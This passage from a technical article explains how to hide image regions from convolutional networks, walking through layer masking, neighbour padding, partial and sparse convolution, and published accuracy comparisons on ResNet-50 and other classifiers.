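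Training widens the effective field, but not to the size of the full receptive field. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network to label street scenes. Its top layer had a receptive field 505 pixels wide, but the effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and almost 150 afterwards. Neighbouring cells in that layer are 16 pixels apart, so the trained effective field extends about four cells in each direction.

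If the mask edge is long and straight, and the influence of pixels on a cell falls off with distance as a Gaussian, a cell centred on the edge receives half of its total influence from hidden pixels. The share falls to 16% for a cell one standard deviation into the visible side, and to about 2% at two standard deviations. Most of the leaked content is therefore in the ring of cells just outside the mask, which a tight mask around an object leaves in place.

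The calculation gives a typical pattern, which a single image may not follow. Luo and colleagues measure a pixel's influence by how much a cell changes when the pixel changes very slightly, averaged over many inputs. Hiding a face changes thousands of pixels by a large amount, so a cell some distance away may respond more strongly than the average suggests.

### Early and late masks compared

In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) compared early masking, which sets the background pixels to zero in the image, with late masking, which sets the background cells to zero in the last feature map. A separate segmentation network outlined the bird in each picture. They trained networks to recognise the 200 bird species in the CUB dataset, where backgrounds can give the species away because they tend to show its habitat.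 They then tested the networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of CUB birds pasted onto other backgrounds.

If a mask blocked the background completely, replacing the background should hardly affect accuracy. The table shows the percentage of birds identified correctly by two versions of ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022. In one version, only the final classification layer was trained on the bird photographs, while in the other, all the layers were.

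| Background masked in | Final layer trained: CUB → Waterbirds | Drop (points) | All layers trained: CUB → Waterbirds | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88.0 → 66.0 | 22.0 | 89.6 → 76.2 | 13.4 |
| Last feature map | 87.7 → 78.0 | 9.7 | 88.8 → 78.4 | 10.3 |
| Image | 85.7 → 80.1 | 5.6 | 90.3 → 87.0 | 3.3 |

When only the final layer is trained, the late mask removes more than half of the drop. Aniraj and colleagues take this as a sign that the features over the bird mostly describe the bird. When all the layers are trained, late masking has little advantage over no masking. This may be because the earlier layers learn to move background information into the cells over the bird, where the mask does not remove it. Nothing in the training discourages this, because the background helps identify the species in CUB.

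Even the early mask leaves a drop of 3.3 points. Mistakes in the outlines could account for some of it, because the segmentation network was less accurate on Waterbirds than on CUB.

Moving the mask one stage earlier in the network improved the small ConvNeXt by 4 points on Waterbirds, but the large one by only 0.3. Masking the image itself worked better than masking at either stage for every model size. In a vision transformer of similar size to ConvNeXt-B, with only the final layer trained, late masking made no difference on Waterbirds. Attention lets every token draw on the whole image, so by the last layer the tokens over the bird can also contain information about the background.

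These networks were trained with the same masks they were tested on, so they could adapt to black backgrounds. An experimenter who probes a finished network can't rely on that adaptation, and an early mask may work much worse.

Wallenberg and Forssén, in *Attentional Masking for Pre-trained Deep Networks*, come closer to that situation because they applied masks only after the network had been trained. Their pictures contained several objects, and the mask marked the one the network had to name. They varied the mask's size and compared each method's lowest error rate with the error rate without a mask. Masking the image along the object's outline reduced errors by 35%, compared with 9% for feature masking in the style of Dai and his co-authors. On 40 pictures from a robot's cameras, the reductions were 83% and 12%.

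Receptive fields only partly explain this weak result. The network pooled its last feature map into four grids of different coarseness, and the late mask covered only the finest, so information about the other objects could bypass the mask through the remaining three. The experiment shows that this form of late masking isolates an object poorly, but it does not show how much information would have leaked through a mask over all four grids.

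### Questions that a late mask can answer

In a ResNet-50, masking the last feature map amounts to simple subtraction. Global average pooling gives all 49 cells equal weight, so the score for a class is

score = b + (1/49) Σ w·h_ij,

where h_ij is the list of 2,048 features at one cell, w is the list of weights for the class and b is a constant. Setting a cell to zero removes exactly its term, w·h_ij / 49. No further run is needed, because all 49 terms can be read off at once. Together they form a class activation map, the heat map that many programs stretch over the photograph to show where the evidence for a class lies.

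Zeroing cells also lowers each feature's average. If all 49 cells had the same values and 9 are set to zero, every average falls by 18%, even though the other 40 cells haven't changed. Dividing by the number of visible cells instead of by 49 corrects this, as Balasubramanian and Feizi do in layer masking.

Stretching such a map over the image assumes that each cell describes the pixels beneath it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested this with their modified VGG-16 on 200 pictures with one animal in the upper part and another in the rows that cannot affect the output. Seven of the eight methods highlighted those rows. In maps from Grad-CAM, the best-known method, the rows held about 22% of the total magnitude, compared with 49% for an evenly bright map. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for the whole grid, so it also highlights cells that the later layers ignore. This particular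 error does not occur in the last map of a ResNet-50, because the later layers weight all cells equally.

HiResCAM, the eighth method, weights each cell separately and highlighted none of the unused rows. Its maps were blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image has no influence on the output. HiResCAM correctly showed which cells the later layers used, but those cells depended on pixels from a much larger area.

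A single late mask is therefore the right tool when the question is what the later layers do with the features at a location, including any information the earlier layers have already put there. Labelling segments is one such task. Context from outside the segment does no harm there and may help, since grass around an animal-shaped segment is evidence that the animal is a cow. A developer can also zero the cells over the background to test directly whether a classifier uses them at all.

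If zeroing the cells over the dog's owner leaves the "dog" score unchanged, the later layers did not need the features at those positions. The owner's face and hands may still have raised the score by changing the features in neighbouring cells over the dog. To measure what the owner's pixels contributed, the experimenter has to keep them out of the network from the first layer on.

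## Masking at every layer: the procedure step by step

Layer masking, which Balasubramanian and Feizi presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2023, keeps hidden pixels out of the network at every layer. It works on an ordinary trained network without changing the weights and passes a mask through the layers together with the image. Before each layer, it deletes the values under the mask, and afterwards it works out which cells of the new feature map still count as hidden.

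Cells near the mask edge are difficult because the kernel's window there covers both visible and hidden cells. Discarding every output computed from such a mixed window would shrink the visible area at each layer. In ResNet-50, the receptive field of every cell in the last map includes the centre of the image, so a single hidden pixel there would mean discarding the whole map.

Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore keep an output if its window contains at least one visible cell. Zeros in the window's hidden cells would produce false edges, so the method fills those cells with values from the visible side.

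### Neighbour padding

Let x be the grid that enters a layer, m its mask (1 for visible, 0 for hidden) and k the width of the layer's kernel. Neighbour padding works as follows:

1. Multiply x by m, which sets the hidden cells to zero. Make a working copy of m to record which cells have known values.
2. For each cell, add up the values in the 3×3 square around it and count the known cells in the same square.
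3. Give each unknown cell that has at least one known neighbour the sum divided by the count.
4. Mark the newly filled cells as known in the working copy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until k rounds are complete.

With f as a 3×3 grid of ones and ∗ as convolution, one round is

e = (1 − m) ⊙ (x′ ∗ f) / (m ∗ f + ε),
x′ ← x′ + e,
m ← min(1, m + m ∗ f),

where x′ starts as x ⊙ m, and ε = 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero where a cell has no known neighbours. Each feature map is filled separately, but all the maps in a layer share one mask.

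Two details are easy to get wrong in code. The formula overwrites m, but the next step of layer masking needs the original mask, so the rounds must run on a copy of m. Also, the paper's text describes the fill as the average of the "non-zero neighbors", while its algorithm divides by the number of known neighbours, including those that are zero. The algorithm's version is the one to use, because many visible cells are zero after a ReLU, and leaving them out of the count would make the fill too large.

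Only k − 1 of the k rounds are necessary, because a window with at least one visible cell extends at most k − 1 cells into the hole. A 7×7 kernel therefore needs six rounds.

### A worked example with one row

The example row has nine cells, with the values 4, 6 and 8, then four hidden cells, then 2 and 2. The filter subtracts each cell's left neighbour from its right neighbour, so it responds to changes in brightness along the row. The example omits the outputs at the two ends because they depend on the padding around the frame.

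| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible values | 4 | 6 | 8 | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden | 2 | 2 |
| Row after neighbour padding | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Filter output with zeros in the hole | | 4 | −6 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | |
| Filter output with neighbour padding | | 4 | 2 | 0 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 | |
| Mask for the next layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

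In the first round, position 4 has one known neighbour, the 8 on its left, so it becomes 8. Position 7 becomes 2 in the same way. The second round fills positions 5 and 6 from these new values, leaving nothing to fill in the third. If the hole had been three positions wide, the middle one would have had a known neighbour on both sides and become their average, 5.

The visible values rise towards the hole. With zeros in the hole, the filter outputs −6 and −8 at the hole's left edge, which indic
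a steep fall in brightness that the photograph doesn't contain. With neighbour padding, it outputs 2 and 0. Padding repeats the last value instead of continuing the slope, so the filter's response fades out at the edge. This is still an error, but it is smaller and less likely to look like an object's outline.

The padded row also has an artificial jump from 8 to 2, where the fill from the left meets the fill from the right. This jump makes the filter output −6 at positions 5 and 6. But the windows at those positions contain only hidden cells, so the new mask marks both as hidden and the next layer discards their values.

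Balasubramanian and Feizi show the same effect in a picture of a dog with a square hidden in the middle. When they set the square to zero at every layer, a ResNet-50 feature map after the first residual block had a bright line along the top of the square. The line disappeared with neighbour padding. They suspect that edge-sensitive kernels cause the line, which fits the arithmetic above.

### The rule for each kind of layer

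Every layer receives a pair, the features and their mask, and passes on a new pair. Four rules cover a ResNet-50.

| Operation | New features | New mask |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution or pooling with a small window | The layer applied to the neighbour-padded input | Max-pooling of m with the same kernel size and stride |
| Batch normalisation, ReLU, 1×1 convolution | The layer applied to x ⊙ m | m, reduced by the stride if there is one |
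| Addition at a skip connection | (x₁ + x₂) ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂ | m₁ ⊙ m₂ |
| Global average pooling | mean(x ⊙ m) / mean(m) | None, because the grid has ended |

Max-pooling the mask implements the rule that one visible cell is enough, since the maximum of a window of ones and zeros is 1 if any cell in it is 1. The mask needs the same amount of padding as the image, or the two grids will no longer line up. Cells outside the frame never count as visible.

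The padding around the image border should stay zero, because the network was trained with zeros there. Neighbour padding is only for the masked region.

The hidden cells don't stay zero after batch normalisation, but this is harmless because the next operation multiplies by the mask again. The network must run in evaluation mode, where batch normalisation uses fixed averages from training. In training mode, it would compute new averages that include the hidden cells.

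At a skip connection, a cell stays visible only if both branches mark it as visible. The convolutional branch often has a smaller hole than the skip branch, so this rule discards some outputs computed partly from visible cells. Balasubramanian and Feizi consider this loss of information negligible. Keeping those outputs would also cause a problem, because the skip branch has no value to add to them and the network was trained on the sum of both branches.

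Global average pooling divides by the number of visible cells, so the averages do not fall as they do with a plain late mask. The layers that follow work as normal.

### How the hole shrinks

Because one visible cell is enough, each kernel wider than one cell makes the hole smaller. A layer with stride one turns a hole w cells wide into one of

w − k + 1

cells, or closes it if the result is zero or less. With a larger stride, this number is also divided by the stride and then rounded up or down, depending on how the hole lines up with the grid.

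In a ResNet-50, the first convolution has a kernel width of 7 and a stride of 2, so it shrinks a 16-pixel hole to (16 − 7 + 1) / 2 = 5 cells wide. Max-pooling, with a width of 3 and a stride of 2, gives (5 − 3 + 1) / 2 = 1.5, so the hole is then one or two cells wide. The next 3×3 convolution would close a hole of either size.

The skip connection preserves the hole. The hole closes in the convolutional branch, but the skip branch has only an identity or a 1×1 convolution, neither of which shrinks it. Multiplying the two branches' masks restores the hole in every block, so it stays the same size within a stage. Between stages, the skip branch keeps every second cell, so the hole shrinks roughly in proportion to the grid.

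The table shows the widths of three square holes as they pass through a ResNet-50. Each hole has its top-left corner at pixel (80, 80) of a 224×224 image. Moving a hole by a pixel or two changes some of the widths by one.

| After | Grid | 16-pixel hole | 32-pixel hole | 64-pixel hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112×112 | 5 | 13 | 29 |
| Max-pooling | 56×56 | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| First stage | 56×56 | 1 | 5 | 13 |
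| Second stage | 28×28 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Third stage | 14×14 | closed | 1 | 3 |
| Fourth stage | 7×7 | closed | 1 | 2 |

VGG-16 has no skip connections, so its holes close much sooner. Its five blocks each have two or three 3×3 convolutions followed by 2×2 pooling. Every convolution makes the hole two cells narrower, and pooling roughly halves it. The 64-pixel hole shrinks to 62 and 60 cells, then to 30 after pooling. The second block reduces it to 28, 26 and 12, and the third to 10, 8, 6 and 2. The first convolution of the fourth block closes it. With a less favourable alignment, the hole can enter that block three cells wide and close one convolution later.

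In a network without skip connections, a cell is hidden only if its entire receptive field is hidden. The receptive fields in VGG-16's last convolutional map are 196 pixels wide, so a hole that doesn't touch the image border must be at least that wide to hide any cell in that map.

### What happens once a hole has closed

When a hole closes, every cell in the map counts as visible, including the cells where the hole was. The values in those cells come from the padding and from whatever visible cells their windows included. Later layers process them like the rest of the photograph, and global average pooling gives them full weight.

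With a 16-pixel hole in the input to a ResNet-50, only one of the 16 cells centred in the hole is still hidden after max-pooling, early in the network. The other 15 are treated as visible, though some depend mostly on padding. One of them has a receptive field 11 pixel columns wide, and it is treated as visible because one of those columns lies outside the hole.

The same is true when many small patches are hidden. If half of the 196 patches are hidden at random, as in the tests of missingness bias, only about 18% of the cells are hidden after max-pooling, by calculation, and about 12% in the last map. The network processes most of the missing half as padded content.

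Balasubramanian and Feizi describe layer masking as running the network only on the unmasked part of the image. That is a fair description for a large hole in a ResNet-50, where many cells stay hidden through the last layer. For small holes, and for almost any hole in VGG-16, the method is closer to a local fill, and the output is what the network would predict if the region were a smooth extension of its surroundings.

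It still differs from painting that extension onto the photograph, because the padding happens again at each layer for as long as part of the hole remains. Averaging the pixels of a dog's coat destroys the texture of the fur, but a later layer may represent the coat with a feature that is high wherever there is fur, and averaging that feature's values keeps them high. So if part of the hole remains in the later layers, the padded content can contain more of the surrounding texture than any average of pixels would.

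### How clean the removal is

With layer masking, the output doesn't depend on the hidden pixels at all, which is the first condition for a clean removal. The first operation multiplies those pixels by zero, and every later value is computed only from the visible pixels and the mask. This holds for a mask of any shape, down to a single pixel, whereas token dropping in a vision transformer can remove only whole patches. If changing the hidden pixels alters the output by more than rounding error, the code has a bug.

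The second condition, independence from the mask itself, holds only approximately, because the mask determines which cells are filled, which neighbours they copy, which outputs are discarded and what the final average is divided by. In their conclusion, Balasubramanian and Feizi claim that the output depends only on the unmasked input and not on the masking pattern. They describe the method more accurately in their abstract, where they write that it can "eliminate or minimize" the influence of the mask's shape and colour.

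How visible the mask remains depends on the surroundings. In front of a plain wall, neighbour padding reproduces the wall, so kernels in the first layer detect no edge. On grass or gravel, averaging weakens the texture. Along a straight mask edge, each cell in the first padded ring is the average of three visible neighbours. If the texture varies at random from pixel to pixel, its contrast falls to 58% of the original in the first ring and to 48% in the second. A kernel that responds to fine texture can still detect where the visible part ends, but the change is much weaker than at the border of a black patch.

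Padding can also extend an object that is meant to stay visible. If a dog's owner is hidden but the dog is not, the padding copies the colour of the dog's coat up to six pixels into the owner's place before the first convolution, and later layers extend the dog's features in the same way. The network may then receive slightly more evidence for "dog" than the visible pixels contain. If the owner stands against a hedge, the padding on that side extends the hedge, and the procedure cannot determine whether the dog or the hedge belongs in the gap.

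### Partial convolution

Neighbour padding is one of several ways to handle windows that are partly hidden. Partial convolution ignores the hidden cells and scales up what is left. The method comes from work on inpainting, and *Image Inpainting for Irregular Holes Using Partial Convolutions* (2018) defines its output as

x′ = Wᵀ(X ⊙ M) · k² / sum(M) + b,

where W is the kernel, X the values in the window, M the mask for the window and b a constant that belongs to the kernel. If the window has no visible cells, the output is zero. The rule for the next mask is the same as in layer masking, since one visible cell is enough, and the paper notes that after enough layers any mask ends up as all ones.

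The scaling is correct for a kernel that averages. With three weights of 1/3, a window containing 6, 8 and a hidden cell set to zero gives 14/3 ≈ 4.7. Multiplying by 3/2 gives 7, the average of the two visible values.

For a kernel that detects edges, scaling makes the false edge that neighbour padding removed up to three times as strong as with plain zeros. In the one-row example, the output of −6 has two visible cells in its window and becomes −6 × 3/2 = −9. The output of −8 has only one and becomes −8 × 3 = −24.

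Balasubramanian and Feizi give the same explanation for why partial convolution did even worse than zero padding in a trained ResNet-50. In inpainting, training can adapt the kernels to the scaled values, and the important information is often near the edge of the hole. Retraining a finished classifier to adapt its kernels would change the model being tested.

In *Partial Convolution based Padding*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2018) apply the same scaling at the image border, treating the padding as the hole, and report better accuracy on ImageNet than with zero padding. The scaling is therefore not harmful in general, and it probably did poorly in the masking experiment because the network's weights were trained without it.

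### Sparse convolution

Sparse convolution keeps the hole at a fixed size. *Submanifold Sparse Convolutional Networks* (Graham and van der Maaten, 2017) presents a version designed for data that is mostly empty, such as pen strokes or three-dimensional scans. An ordinary 3×3 convolution spreads a single occupied cell to 9 cells, and a second one spreads it to 25, so the empty space soon fills up and the savings from skipping it disappear. The submanifold version computes an output only where the cell at the centre of the window is occupied, so the pattern of occupied cells stays the same from layer to layer until the grid changes size.

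In networks with parallel branches, the branches can end up with different sets of occupied cells. Graham and van der Maaten avoid this by using the same kind of strided convolution in both branches wherever the grid shrinks, so that the two sets match. Layer masking is applied to an already trained network and can't change its architecture, so it multiplies the two branches' masks instead.

*Designing BERT for Convolutional Networks* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) and *ConvNeXt V2* (Woo, Debnath and colleagues, 2023) both use sparse convolution on partly hidden photographs. They hide 60% of each image, in patches of 32×32 pixels, and train a convolutional network to reconstruct the hidden patches. This is pre-training, a phase without labels that comes before the network learns its actual task.

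Tian and colleagues explain that setting the patches to zero is unsuitable for this because it distorts the distribution of pixel values and wastes computation on empty areas. The holes also vanish, because each ordinary convolution produces non-zero values a little further inside them. Holes erode the same way in layer masking, but there a mask records which cells are still hidden.

Woo and colleagues choose the hidden patches on the grid of the network's last stage and enlarge that mask for the earlier stages. A 32-pixel patch corresponds to exactly one cell in the last map, so its edges fall between cells at every stage and no cell is partly hidden. Woo and colleagues also point out that sparse convolution gives the same result as multiplying by the mask before and after an ordinary convolution. It can therefore be added to an existing network with two multiplications per layer.

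Using sparse convolution to hide regions from a finished classifier brings back the false edge. In the one-row example, sparse convolution produces no output at position 4, which removes the −8. But position 3 is visible, and its window still contains a zero in place of the hidden neighbour, so its output is still −6. A network can learn to handle such values during pre-training, but later fine-tuning on complete images with ordinary convolutions may remove some of that tolerance. Even a network pre-trained this way therefore needs testing before one relies on sparse convolution to hide regions from it.

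Layer masking and sparse convolution are most similar within a stage of a ResNet, where both keep the masked region in the same place from block to block. But layer masking fills the region with neighbouring features before each 3×3 convolution and clears it again when the branches merge, so the kernels are never applied to a block of zeros.

### What it takes to run

Layer masking requires access to the network's layers, so unlike a painted fill, it can't be used on a classifier available only through an online interface. Sridhar and colleagues raise this objection to all methods that work inside the network, and add that such changes are non-trivial and specific to one architecture. They are arguing for an alternative that needs only the output scores, but the objection is sound. Although layer masking changes no weights, someone still has to replace every operation with a version that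 accepts a mask.

The four rules above are enough for a ResNet. Other designs raise further questions:

- **Concatenation.** DenseNet joins feature maps by stacking them instead of adding them. The formal description of layer masking has no rule for this, although Balasubramanian and Feizi also ran the method on DenseNet. Multiplying the masks, as at a skip connection, is the obvious choice.
- **Squeeze-and-excitation blocks.** These compute the average of each feature map and use it to strengthen or weaken the map. The average has to be divided by the visible share, as in global average pooling.
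- **Global response normalisation.** ConvNeXt V2 measures the overall strength of each feature map and divides it by the mean strength of all the maps. Hidden cells must be set to zero first, but no correction for the visible share is needed if the hole lowers all the strengths in the same proportion, because the division cancels it.
- **Flattened maps.** VGG-16 feeds every cell of its last map into a fully connected layer with separate weights. Dividing by the visible share makes no sense there. Any cells that are still hidden can only be set to zero or padded, though few holes last that long.

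The extra computation is moderate. ResNet-50 has one 7×7 convolution, one 3×3 pooling layer and sixteen 3×3 convolutions that need padding. Running k rounds of neighbour averaging for each k×k layer takes 7 + 3 + 16 × 3 = 58 rounds per image, or 40 with k − 1 rounds per layer. Each round computes two 3×3 sums, one over the features and one over the mask.

The larger drawback for an occlusion map is that every position of the square needs a complete pass through the network, because the mask takes effect at the first convolution. With a single late mask, the positions can share the early layers' computation.

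## How well predictions survive each method, with and without training on masked images

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared layer masking with blackout and greyout by measuring how often a ResNet-50 still classified ImageNet photographs correctly as more of each photograph was hidden. They divided each photograph into about 200 segments in three ways: with a grid of 16×16-pixel patches, with the SLIC algorithm, and with the Quickshift algorithm. SLIC groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into compact segments. Quickshift follows contours more freely and produces segments of very different sizes.

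They hid the segments in random order, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient. They ranked each segment by the total salience of its pixels, taken from Salient ImageNet, a collection of maps that mark the pixels important for each class.

Plotting accuracy against the share of segments hidden gives a curve that starts at the accuracy on intact photographs and ends near chance. The area under this curve is the average accuracy across all shares hidden, so a larger area means predictions survive masking better. The table also gives the area under the curve for class entropy, which is low when the network mostly predicts a few classes.

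| Segments | Hidden in this order | Accuracy: blackout | Accuracy: greyout | Accuracy: layer masking | Entropy: blackout | Entropy: greyout | Entropy: layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 patches | Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 | 2.574 | 3.289 | 5.651 |
| 16×16 patches | Most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 | 4.570 | 4.807 | 5.782 |
| 16×16 patches | Least salient first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 | 5.406 | 5.642 | 5.879 |
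| SLIC | Random | 0.347 | 0.418 | 0.542 | 4.815 | 5.022 | 5.607 |
| SLIC | Most salient first | 0.200 | 0.234 | 0.294 | 3.976 | 4.229 | 4.763 |
| SLIC | Least salient first | 0.657 | 0.702 | 0.756 | 5.661 | 5.808 | 5.876 |
| Quickshift | Random | 0.395 | 0.463 | 0.551 | 4.988 | 5.327 | 5.698 |
| Quickshift | Most salient first | 0.124 | 0.137 | 0.159 | 2.224 | 2.362 | 2.572 |
| Quickshift | Least salient first | 0.767 | 0.787 | 0.806 | 5.824 | 5.875 | 5.892 |

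Layer masking had the highest accuracy and the highest entropy in all nine settings. Its lead over greyout was 0.337 for random patches but about 0.02 for Quickshift segments in either salience order. The ResNet-50 classified more than 70% of the photographs correctly under layer masking, even when half of the patches were hidden at random.

If the entropies use natural logarithms, blackout's value of 2.574 for random patches is equivalent to predictions spread evenly over about 13 classes. Greyout's 3.289 is equivalent to about 27 classes, and layer masking's 5.651 to about 285.

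Low entropy can also have causes other than the fill. When Quickshift segments are hidden most salient first, layer masking has an entropy of 2.572, almost the same as blackout on random patches. This is probably because the test ranks segments by the total salience of their pixels, which favours large segments. The curve counts segments, not area, so the first few steps probably remove most of the picture and leave the network little to tell one photograph from another. With random patches, half of the picture is still visible halfway through the test.

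### Why scattered patches hurt most

Under blackout, hiding patches at random did more damage than hiding the most important ones first (0.181 against 0.340). Greyout showed the same reversal. Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest this is because scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword, whereas the most salient patches mostly lie together and form a single blob.

Scattering the hidden patches also makes the mask edge much longer. If 98 of the 196 patches are hidden at random, about 183 of the 364 borders between neighbouring patches separate a hidden patch from a visible one, giving roughly 2,900 pixels of edge. Hiding the left half of the photograph covers the same area with an edge of 224 pixels.

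Hiding random patches also makes the visible content harder to use. After the first stage of a ResNet-50, a cell's receptive field is 35 pixels wide, so it overlaps at least nine patches. If half of the patches are hidden at random, the chance that all nine are visible is below 1 in 500, so nearly every cell's receptive field includes some fill. If the left half of the image is hidden instead, 24 of the 28 columns of cells over the visible half have receptive fields that contain no fill.

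*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) offers some support from a different experiment. Random masking sometimes led to much worse performance on a 56×56 grid than on a 16×16 grid, which, according to the paper, suggests that finer masks may take the images further from the training data.

With layer masking, the three removal orders rank as expected. The area for patches is 0.703 when the least salient go first, 0.577 in random order and 0.484 when the most salient go first. Small scattered holes should do less harm than the loss of the main object, because the surroundings also show most of what the holes remove. This ranking is better evidence for layer masking than its high scores alone, because it suggests that accuracy now depends mainly on what the mask removes.

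### Which part of layer masking does the work

Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested reduced versions of the method. The figures below are averages over several kinds of segment and orders of removal.

| Version | Accuracy | Class entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout | 0.388 | 4.647 |
| Greyout | 0.440 | 4.941 |
| Layer masking with zeros instead of neighbour padding | 0.450 | 5.039 |
| Layer masking in the first two residual blocks only | 0.510 | 5.096 |
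| Layer masking in all layers | 0.560 | 5.602 |

Without neighbour padding, layer masking was barely more accurate than greyout. Most of its gain therefore depends on the values that fill the hidden region. Carrying a mask through the network and deleting the hidden cells at every layer achieves little if the kernels still process a block of zeros at the region's edge.

In the row for two residual blocks, "blocks" probably means stages, because a ResNet-50 has sixteen residual blocks in four stages and Balasubramanian and Feizi describe this version as masking half of the layers. They conclude that it achieves much of the improvement. That is fair for accuracy, where it has 58% of the full method's gain over greyout. It has only 23% of the gain in entropy, so its predictions are more concentrated in a few classes than the accuracy suggests.

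The published averages don't quite match the main results either. The nine accuracy figures for layer masking average 0.541, while the published average is 0.560, perhaps because the two tables cover different settings. Layer masking's advantage over greyout is 0.121 by the published averages and 0.100 by the nine settings.

Balasubramanian and Feizi announce another version that masks and pads only the first convolution with its batch normalisation and ReLU, but their table has no row for it. This version would have been the closest to an ordinary fill, because the network runs as usual after the first layer. The only pixel fills in the comparison are black and grey, so it doesn't measure how much layer masking gains over a good interpolated fill painted onto the photograph before the network runs.

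Results for AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, suggest the gain could be modest. Its first convolution has an 11×11 kernel and a stride of four, so a single 16-pixel hole shrinks to one or two cells, and the next pooling layer closes it. After that, the network treats the whole map as visible. Neighbour padding therefore acts on such a hole only at the start, yet layer masking raised accuracy on random patches from 0.181 with greyout to 0.449. This comparison isn't conclusive, because adjacent hidden patches form larger holes that last longer. Repeating the ResNet-50 test with the neighbour padding painted onto the image would settle the question.

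Partial convolution reached an accuracy of 0.192 on random patches, close to blackout and below greyout. Its entropy was 3.859, higher than for either fill, so its wrong answers were more varied but no fewer. Entropy is therefore not enough to measure quality by itself, because random guessing would produce the highest entropy.

### Networks that saw grey areas in training

Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated the comparison on seven more networks. Three had been trained on images with grey areas produced by data augmentation, which distorts training images so that the network learns to handle variation. RandAugment, for example, rotates and shifts photographs, and programs typically fill the empty corners with grey. The table gives the accuracy area for random patches.

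| Network | Grey areas in training | Blackout | Greyout | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| WideResNet-50 | No | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.609 |
| DenseNet | No | 0.173 | 0.256 | 0.477 |
| SqueezeNet | No | 0.117 | 0.154 | 0.472 |
| AlexNet | No | 0.115 | 0.181 | 0.449 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.605 |
| MobileNet-v3 | Yes | 0.272 | 0.621 | 0.605 |
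| EfficientNet | Yes | 0.252 | 0.661 | 0.561 |

For the three networks trained on images with grey squares, greyout beats layer masking. Layer masking scores about the same on both versions of ResNet-50 (0.577 and 0.605), but greyout's score triples, from 0.240 to 0.723, because the second version was trained on grey squares. The better masking method for an architecture can therefore depend on its training.

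Tolerance of grey doesn't always extend to other colours. EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3 do well with grey patches, but with black ones they do almost as badly as an ordinary ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 trained with grey also does well with black patches, even better than with layer masking. However, layer masking does better than blackout when the hidden segments follow the contours of the picture.

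DenseNet is the weakest case for layer masking among the networks trained without grey. On random Quickshift segments, layer masking and greyout both score 0.456, and greyout has the higher entropy. Layer masking has no formal rule for DenseNet's stacked feature maps, which may contribute to the poor result, but no experiment isolates the cause.

### What surviving accuracy proves

Accuracy should fall when a good masking method hides the content that determines an image's label. If a photograph's only dog is completely hidden and the network still predicts "dog", then either the surroundings suggest a dog or information about the dog has leaked.

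Hiding patches in random order gives the clearest comparison, because the order doesn't depend on the image and the outline of the mask therefore contains no information about the class. Blackout, greyout and layer masking also all keep the hidden pixels out of the network. Any accuracy above chance must therefore come from the visible patches. These are the same for all three methods, so a difference in accuracy shows how much each method interferes with the network's use of them.

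By this reasoning, layer masking interferes far less than black or grey with an ordinary ResNet-50. It still causes some interference, as the ResNet-50 trained with grey shows. That network scores 0.723 under greyout, so the visible patches contain enough for it to reach at least this level, but it scores 0.118 lower under layer masking. There is no comparable reference score for the ordinary ResNet-50. Balasubramanian and Feizi note that vision transformers' predictions survive masking even better, but these networks may simply recognise more from the same visible patches.

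The other two orders are harder to interpret because the mask follows the content of the picture. A method could keep accuracy high by letting the network use the mask's outline rather than the part of the picture that is still visible.

Even on random patches, a high score doesn't make a method suitable for every test. Generative inpainting, which Balasubramanian and Feizi did not include, would probably score very well, even though it can repaint the snout that a test is meant to remove. Neighbour padding also extends the surroundings into the hidden region, though much more crudely, so part of its score may come from restoring the texture of a coat or a meadow. The accuracy area measures how well the network predicts without a region, but it doesn't show whether the change in a score equals the region's contribution.

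### Training on masked images

The results for grey-trained networks suggest another remedy, which is to keep the crude fill and train the network to handle it. Jain and colleagues tried this by training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a random half of the patches in each image blacked out and the other training settings unchanged. They did the same for the transformer ViT-S, but dropped tokens instead of blacking out patches.

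They then hid patches from test photographs and counted how many predictions stayed the same. The retrained ResNet-50 kept its predictions with many more patches hidden than the ordinary one did. Retraining barely changed the transformer's results, because dropping tokens already had little effect on its predictions. Retraining also made tests of attribution maps on the ResNet-50 more informative, since masking alone no longer changed most predictions.

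A network trained on masked images needs no special code for masking, and each test takes a single ordinary run. Training takes much longer: Jain and colleagues report about 20 hours on four V100 graphics processors for a ResNet-50.

The more serious objection is that the retrained network is a different network. Jain and colleagues warn that findings about it may not hold for the original, and Balasubramanian and Feizi call it "only a surrogate". In the case of the dog and its owner, the original network may have learned to use the person as a shortcut. When a network is trained with half of every picture missing, the person may be hidden, so the network may learn to use many cues, each of them weakly. Testing it could then show little reliance on people because the training reduced that reliance, even though the original network still relies on them heavily.

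This objection doesn't apply if the retrained network is the one that will be used. A developer who trains with hidden patches from the start can test the final network with the same kind of mask, but someone auditing an existing network can't.

The training masks also need to resemble the test masks. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that retraining may be infeasible when mask shapes vary a lot. Training on random square patches doesn't necessarily prepare a network for a grey area shaped like a person, and the poor results of EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3 with black patches show that the tolerance a network acquires can be narrow.

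### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, made retraining the basis of a test for attribution maps. They called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR trains a new network on damaged pictures, so that their unfamiliarity no longer explains a fall in accuracy:

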